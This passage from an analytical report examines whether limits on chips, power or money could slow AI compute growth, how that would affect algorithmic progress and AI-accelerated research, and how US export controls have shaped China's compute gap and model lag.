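The first year's evidence mostly goes against a slowdown in spending. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, faster than the 2.2-fold growth Edelman and Ho started from. Large technology companies had also committed to trillions of dollars of future payments without waiting for the returns on their current projects.

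Investors may not have to wait as long for evidence as the argument assumes. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so investors learned a good deal about demand while the next data centres were still being built. They cannot tell from existing models' revenue what a much larger model will earn, but that revenue can lead lenders and shareholders to fund the next stage early.

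Data centres have also been built faster than expected. In 2025, Edelman and Ho reported that Meta's Hyperion site, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, was due in late 2029 or 2030. By late 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That much computing power would probably need more than 1.5 gigawatts, so if this date holds, Meta will have built the site about two years ahead of the earlier schedule.

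Electricity could still hold back later projects. Grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints in the United States, which had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* allows for a slowdown and projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. That is 1.5- to 1.7-fold growth a year, about half the rate at which OpenAI's power capacity grew in 2024 and 2025. Computing power would grow faster than power capacity, because newer chips need less electricity for the same work.

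Chip factories are the best evidence for the lead-time argument. Components ran short in 2026 even though buyers had plenty of money. Delivery times for chipmaking equipment had stretched to eight months by October, Tom's Hardware reported. A single supplier can still increase its output quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, which together had the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. But it could do this only because factories already had the capacity to make them, and new capacity takes years to build.

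### How to tell which limit binds

A calculator from a Stanford University course assumes that the supply of compute can grow only as fast as the scarcest of four things: chips, memory, energy and networking. If demand grows faster than that, prices rise. In one of its scenarios, chip production speeds up and energy becomes the limit instead. The course materials note that the four are not really independent, because more chips need more energy.

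Unlike a shortage of chips, a shortage of money among buyers forces suppliers to cut prices to sell what they make. A shortage of power or buildings is harder to recognise, because new chips can sit in storage while rents for working chips go up.

| Sign | Chips are scarce | Power or buildings are scarce | Money is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of new chips | rises | steady or falls | falls |
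| Rent for working chips | rises | rises | falls |
| Order backlogs | grow at chipmakers | grow at cloud companies | shrink as buyers cancel |
| Idle capacity | very little | new chips wait for a site | chips and factories stand idle |

In late 2026, most signs pointed to a shortage of chips. Memory makers had no spare output, Amazon expected to remain short of capacity in 2027, and cloud companies were fully booked, according to DoNews. A company with weaker credit, such as Oracle, could still run short of money while Amazon ran short of chips.

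Rental prices can mislead because they depend on the measure used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the rent for an H100 was $2.74 an hour in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53, or 29% higher. Comparing one measure in January with the other in October could therefore create a false rise or hide a real one as large as the rise Epoch AI reported by May.

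Short-term changes in rent are even less reliable. In the last week of November, the rent for Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A real shortage of money would probably lower both rents for months.

Order backlogs can exaggerate demand, because buyers who fear a shortage may order more than they need or place the same order with several suppliers. Some orders come from companies that have not yet raised the money to pay for them. OpenAI, for example, still depends partly on its investors to pay for its future compute. A backlog of such orders could shrink quickly if financing became unavailable.

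Idle capacity would be the clearest sign that chips were waiting for power, but companies seldom disclose it. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips were in operation assumes an installation time, so it cannot show whether chips were waiting. CoreWeave installed its chips faster than Epoch AI assumed, which suggests that they did not wait long. If money became the main limit, rental prices for older chips would probably fall first, because their owners can cut prices within days, whereas buyers order new chips months ahead.

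## What slower compute growth does to algorithms and chip design

If developers stop increasing their spending on compute, better chips and algorithms can still raise effective compute. But both come from research, and a shortage of money or chips can slow research too. Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, and AI developers test new algorithms on the same chips they need for training and serving customers.

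### Whether chips keep improving

In Davidson's 2023 model, progress in chips depends on the industry's cumulative research spending. He fitted this relation to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending went with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, a 32-fold increase. If FLOP per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, doubling every 2.6 years, cumulative spending has to double only every 13 years, or grow a little over 5% a year.

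In the forecast, Nesov assumed that price-performance would keep improving after budgets stopped rising. One objection is that if Nvidia's revenue stopped growing, its budget for the research behind those improvements would probably stop growing too, and progress might nearly stop.

Davidson's relation implies a much milder effect. One year's research spending is about 5% of the cumulative total, so freezing yearly spending slows the total's growth gradually. The table shows the results of applying his relation for ten years, starting from a 1.3-fold yearly improvement.

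| Yearly research spending | Improvement in FLOP per dollar over ten years |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing about 5% a year | 14-fold |
| Stays flat | 8-fold |
| Falls by half and stays there | 3-fold |

If research spending stayed flat, FLOP per dollar would still be improving 1.19-fold a year at the end of the decade. The total loss from the freeze would be a little over 0.2 orders of magnitude, about as much as the largest training runs now gain every five months from higher spending.

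Extra research spending also takes effect slowly. If it grew 17% a year, as Davidson assumed it would after the wake-up, then by his relation FLOP per dollar would be improving only about 1.5-fold a year after five years, up from 1.3-fold.

The relation is weak evidence about what would happen if research spending froze, because that spending had been growing for decades. The data cannot separate its effect from the effects of other things that grew with it, such as the number of chips that factories had made and learned from. Flat sales of AI chips need not freeze research spending, though, because sales of phones and PCs also help fund research, and chip designers could put more of their profits into it.

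### Why algorithms might slow down with compute

Algorithmic progress may be much more sensitive to slower compute growth. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that AI's abilities grow in proportion to the growth of compute, partly because developers need compute to find better algorithms.

One measure of AI ability is "time horizon", developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model with a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially.

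Their argument starts from effective compute. Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by *γ* (gamma) per cent. Then

growth of time horizon = *γ* × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The next step is a standard economic model of research, in which experiments improve algorithms but improvements get harder to find:

yearly improvement in *A* is proportional to *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

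Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is experimental compute. *λ* (lambda) sets how much more progress comes from running more experiments, and *β* (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by *A* turns the yearly improvement into a growth rate, which is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. That rate can stay steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

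growth of algorithmic efficiency = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of experimental compute

If a developer keeps dividing its research compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, both grow as fast as the total. Substituting this into the first equation gives

growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of research compute

If *γ*, *λ* and *β* stay constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. Growth here is measured in orders of magnitude, so halving it would mean that compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, and that the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. If a flat budget cut compute growth from fourfold to 1.3-fold a year, each doubling would take about three years.

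Progress in algorithms would slow much sooner than progress in chips, though not instantly, because most research on algorithms is recent. If experimental compute has been growing fourfold a year, three-quarters of all the experimental compute ever used was used in the past year. Whitfill and a co-author estimated *λ*/*β* at about 0.95 for OpenAI, which would make algorithmic efficiency grow 3.7-fold a year. If experimental compute then stayed flat and *λ* were 1, algorithmic efficiency would grow 1.7-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

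The simplest version of the model leaves out human researchers, but including them changes the result little. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

Including AI systems that do research could change the model's results much more. If AI can do the work of researchers, research labour may grow far faster than any company could manage by hiring, and progress might speed up even with a fixed stock of chips. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that compute, not labour, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues say the model is accurate only until a feedback loop begins in which AI speeds up AI research, if one does.

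### The test and the forecast

The derivation works only if *γ* is constant, meaning that multiplying training compute by ten always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes, trained with nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If *γ* is constant, each family should form a straight line on a chart of time horizon against training compute with logarithmic scales, and all the lines should have the same slope.

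They measured the time horizons of the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores. This gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

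The lines flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, so the largest models had too little data for their size. To adjust for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual training compute with the amount a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

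The result supports a steady link between training compute and time horizon, but it comes from only two model families, and the researchers do not consider it decisive. Algorithms barely differed within each family, so the comparison cannot test the more disputed part of the argument, that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would grow as fast as in the last year of the projections. In their forecast, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

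In this forecast, AI reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. It reaches 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives one year late and one due in 2033 arrives five years late. Models reach a given task length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone more.

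The delays could be even longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When the researchers allowed for extra compute to help less as compute grew, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

### Gains that grow with scale

Slower compute growth could also reduce the gains from existing algorithmic ideas, because some, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs.

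*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in algorithms between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped, so together they produced only a 7.9-fold improvement, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Both figures include the switch to the transformer from the older LSTM design.

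The researchers then extrapolated to the much larger training runs of 2023, where they could account for a 3,360-fold improvement. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it learns from contributed another factor of 3.7. Both changes save more compute in larger runs, and together they made up 88% of the total improvement, measured in orders of magnitude.

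If the largest runs stopped growing, developers would keep these savings, but the savings would stop increasing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same research group estimated algorithmic progress at about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. Measured in orders of magnitude, progress at small scale was less than half as fast.

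The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 405 billion in the largest Llama 3.1 model. The study also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers have since improved models a lot through later stages of training, and the study does not show whether those gains depend on scale in the same way.

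Whitfill and colleagues' formula does not separate this effect from the effect of running fewer experiments. Their estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year, comes from models whose training compute was growing, so it may include gains from scale. In a slowdown, researchers would both test fewer ideas and find that some ideas save less compute than they would have in larger runs.

### Whether better ideas can replace compute

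Davidson argued against a firm compute limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Davidson considered compute bottlenecks the best objection to this idea, but not a convincing one.

The objection is that machine learning is an experimental science. A million AI researchers could propose a huge number of ideas, but they would still need chips to find out which ones worked. To make this precise, economists use a formula for production with two inputs:

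pace of progress = [*α* × compute^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × labour^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*ρ* (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other, and *α* (alpha) sets how much compute matters at the start. "Labour" includes both human and AI work. When *ρ* is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so even unlimited labour cannot raise the pace above *α*^(1/*ρ*) times its starting level. The table uses Davidson's assumption that *α* is 0.5.

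| *ρ* | Greatest possible speed-up with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2-fold |
| −0.4 | about 6-fold |
| −0.2 | 32-fold |
| −0.1 | about 1,000-fold |
| 0 | no limit |

Estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to about −0.4, and argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

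Davidson gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero in AI research. The estimates come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI systems doing research could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every researcher at a company as good as its best one would speed up progress sixfold.

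Davidson also argues that better algorithms let developers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a developer can run twice as many experiments on such models. A possible objection is that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. According to Davidson, algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the world had enough chips for fewer and fewer experiments of that size, as the largest runs grew faster than the chip supply.

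That reply shows that researchers can learn from experiments much smaller than the largest runs. But total experimental compute was growing quickly during the same decade, so the reply does not show that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if that growth stopped.

He also argues that AI researchers could reorganise their work to use less compute, and that they need only one way to improve AI without large experiments. They might design better tests, stop failing experiments early or write better software around existing models. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and therefore expects *ρ* to be between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute hardly slows progress until research labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude.

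The ceilings also depend heavily on *α*. With *ρ* at −0.4, the maximum speed-up is about 20-fold if *α* is 0.3 but only 2.4-fold if it is 0.7. A developer with plenty of chips but too few good ideas would therefore gain much more from AI researchers than one with more ideas than it can test.

Davidson tentatively estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware, according to Forethought. That would be enough to cross his difficulty gap of four orders of magnitude. But the estimate covers only this extreme outcome, so it is little help in predicting how much algorithmic progress would slow if no such jump happened.

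Researchers have little direct evidence on *ρ*. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive. They also note that AI systems that do research need chips to run on. If the supply of chips were fixed, a developer could run more of these systems only by making them more efficient or by diverting chips from serving customers, training or experiments.

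Their own model measures AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the model, progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they roughly estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that this figure has been rising.

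They also describe how AI could cause a temporary spurt of progress. Suppose the software that controls a chip puts only 50% of the chip's computing power to use. AI might quickly improve this software, but that could at most double the chip's useful output. Progress would then slow again unless AI also helped with harder problems, such as designing new model architectures, where testing an idea costs much more.

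### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

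The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

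METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it was very unsure of this number and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

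If the central estimate is right, growth in compute does not fully explain progress at Anthropic. Under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, doubling the rate of progress requires research compute to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude a year. A developer whose research compute had been growing fourfold a year would need it to grow 16-fold a year.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and 4.3-fold between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Research and training already took about 60% of its compute spending, so moving all of its compute to research would have added only a factor of 1.7. Together, these would have increased research compute about sevenfold, which by the formula would make progress 1.4 times as fast. Spending is only a rough measure of computing power, but it would have to greatly understate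 the growth in computing power for compute alone to explain a doubling in the pace of progress.

Compute may still have contributed more than METR concluded. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and the company also gives them ten times as much compute, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

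Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, applies this split to METR's 80% and attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to the extra compute. One Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on writing code.

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that the price of compute stays the same however much a company buys. This is doubtful for 2026, when chips were scarce and rental prices were rising. Anthropic's total spending also grew only slightly faster than before, which leaves little room for a tenfold increase in research compute beyond the old trend. Figures on how much compute researchers use would help settle the matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute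 and how much of their research is done by AI.

### What that finding means if compute is capped

Ajeya Cotra, whose Bio Anchors model Davidson built on, now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from both training compute and algorithms. Because only algorithms sped up, they must have been improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She used a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's role.

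She then assumed that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Speeding it up two to three times therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, she estimated that labour would need to increase about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold uplift.

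Self-reports like these are hard to interpret. A tenfold uplift in Cotra's sense means that AI is as useful as making each employee ten times faster at everything, including thinking and meetings. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt applied the same standard to Claude Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model, and considered even a fourfold uplift very unlikely at the time.

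Cotra's calculation can be reversed to find how fast research labour would have to grow if experimental compute stopped growing. Suppose that experimental compute had been growing fourfold a year and research staff 1.6-fold. To keep algorithms improving at the same rate, total research labour, including AI's, would have to grow 6.4-fold a year on Cotra's assumption that labour and compute matter equally. The required growth would be 3.2-fold a year if labour makes up two-thirds of the research input, as Whitfill and a co-author estimated for OpenAI.

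If AI had multiplied each researcher's work tenfold over two years while staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, research labour would have grown about fivefold a year. That would be enough under the OpenAI estimate but not under Cotra's assumption. If *ρ* is below zero, the required growth in labour keeps rising, and eventually no amount of labour is enough.

METR's finding cannot show which of these is right, because Anthropic's compute was growing quickly throughout. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it was judging a company that expected to have many more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. The AI assistants that did the research also ran on part of Anthropic's growing supply of chips. Under a cap, running more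 assistants would leave fewer chips for testing their ideas.

If a cap stopped training compute from growing, effective compute would grow more slowly than before, even if AI kept algorithms improving at the old rate. With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 17.5-fold. To match that with flat training compute, algorithms would have to improve 17.5-fold a year, which is 2.3 times their previous yearly growth in orders of magnitude.

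METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where a program can often check the answer, but crossing Davidson's difficulty gap requires progress on every kind of cognitive task. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other valuable work. AI research might then speed up under a compute cap without bringing full automation any sooner, because full automation also requires skills that are harder to test.

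## A chip limit already in force: Chinese developers under export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Chinese AI developers have since worked under the closest real-world example of a chip cap.

### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Its controls also cover high-bandwidth memory and the equipment that makes advanced chips.

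BIS has tightened the controls "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, but four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration also paused exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, then reversed the decision after Nvidia's chief executive lobbied the president, City Journal reported.

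For most of this time, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them in another country. A rule of 19 November 2026 closes much of that route. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also now requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears that they will reach Chinese users.

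### Why Chinese factories cannot fill the gap

China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Its factories make Huawei's AI chips with older machines, which have to expose the same layer several times to print fine patterns. Each extra step takes time and can introduce faults, so each wafer yields fewer working chips. Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck on 5–7nm-class processes, while Nvidia can move to newer ones.

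Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But by then Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, the total computing power of the chips it produced would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

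In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei shelved plans in September to sell AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand in China.

### The size of the shortfall

Freedom Frequency's *America and China* estimates that the United States has about seven times as much total AI compute as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine times as much. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's AI compute, these ratios give China 8 to 11%, about the share that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. An older estimate, in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, gave China 15% and DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI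 developer, barely 1%.

The difference is also visible in single data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the buildings, worked out how much power that equipment could support, and filled the buildings with the Huawei chips on sale about four months before each one opened. The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. (Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 would make it 5%.)

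China has power to spare, so electricity does not limit Horinger, even though the site draws about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent, nearly three times as much as servers with Nvidia's GB200. The chips are also expensive for their performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $22,000 implied by Nesov's estimate for OpenAI's site in Abilene. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that a limit on chips also reduces how much computing power a given budget can buy.

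Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, counting only the buildings already finished or under construction. Meta's Hyperion site should have 26 times as many by then.

### How DeepSeek and others responded

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been. Later that year DeepSeek released V3, trained on 2,048 H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia sold in China until the United States banned those sales in 2023. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, worth $5.6 million at rental prices. These figures exclude earlier experiments.

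DeepSeek saved compute partly by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, and partly by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 3.4×10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's total. An updated V3 nevertheless scored 137 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, which was two years older.

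American developers were making efficiency gains similar to DeepSeek's without facing export controls, so the chip shortage may not explain DeepSeek's efficiency. DeepSeek's R1, in its May 2025 version, used 4.0×10²⁴ FLOP and scored 142. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, used 4.9×10²⁴ FLOP and scored 140.

Efficiency did not remove the need for compute either. In its report on V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with fewer FLOP, and that the company planned to use more.

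Other developers went abroad for chips. In July 2026 the White House said that Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The new limit on rented computing is low enough to constrain such runs. On 760 H100s, a run the size of V3's would take about five months, and one the size of Grok 4's would take about 60 years.

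Banned chips have also reached China itself. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. If that figure covers only the servers' power, it equals 1.2 to 2 million H100-equivalents, depending on the type of chip. The 907,000 Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 equal only about 690,000 H100-equivalents.

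Chinese developers have adopted domestic chips mainly for inference. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips now run several popular models and are starting to be used to train new ones. Training on them is harder because their software is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

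Many Chinese developers also publish their models' parameters, or weights, which lets customers run the models on their own hardware. Whatever the motive, this saves the developers scarce chips.

### How far behind Chinese models are

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and can change quickly. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145, two points below Grok 4. New models from Moonshot and DeepSeek scored no higher in November and December. By then, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.

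The best measurements for 2026 come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems. On CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

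In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 was available by June, about six months after GPT-5.2's release.

Kimi K3 also came out in July, and some people concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in about 20.

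| Evidence | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average of Chinese models | 2023–2025 | 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Council on Foreign Relations, expert's judgement | July 2026 | 6–8 months |

These figures show no clear trend. Comparisons of open-weight models with closed ones, which overlap with the comparison between China and the United States, give conflicting results. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the lag of open models had shrunk from 6–10 months in early 2025 to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that it had grown slightly, from three months to four. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under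 threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If American progress has sped up, as METR found at Anthropic, a six-month lag now represents more progress than it did in 2024.

### Why the lag is only months

A lag of six to eight months is about what the growth rates imply for a country with a seventh to a ninth of its rival's compute. A sevenfold to ninefold gap is 0.85 to 0.95 OOMs, and effective compute in the largest runs grows by about 1.7 OOMs a year on the central estimate. Chinese developers would therefore be six to seven months behind if they had the same algorithms as American developers and put the same fraction of their compute into large runs. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress widens that range to four to 11 months.

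The calculation also shows why China's progress has not visibly slowed. A constant deficit delays every milestone by the same amount without changing the growth rate. Growth slows only if the deficit keeps increasing. If American compute tripled each year while Chinese compute only doubled, the lag would lengthen by a little over a month a year.

But the calculation assumes that Chinese developers have the same algorithms as the leading developers, and they could not have found all of these with a fraction of the experimental compute. By Whitfill and colleagues' formula, a country that had always had an eighth of the compute, and had to discover all its algorithms itself, would also have algorithms about seven times less efficient. It would then be about a year behind, rather than six or seven months. On these rough numbers, learning from the leading developers cuts the lag nearly in half.

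Some of that learning comes from reading published research, and some from distillation, in which a developer puts up to millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for tougher measures, but there is other evidence, such as Kimi K3's tendency to identify itself as Anthropic's Claude. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that distillation can replace only part of the training process, so a developer still needs chips for the rest.

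If a chip shortage limited all frontier developers, the leaders would have no stronger model to learn from. Chinese developers' short lag is therefore weak evidence of how fast the leaders would progress under such a shortage.

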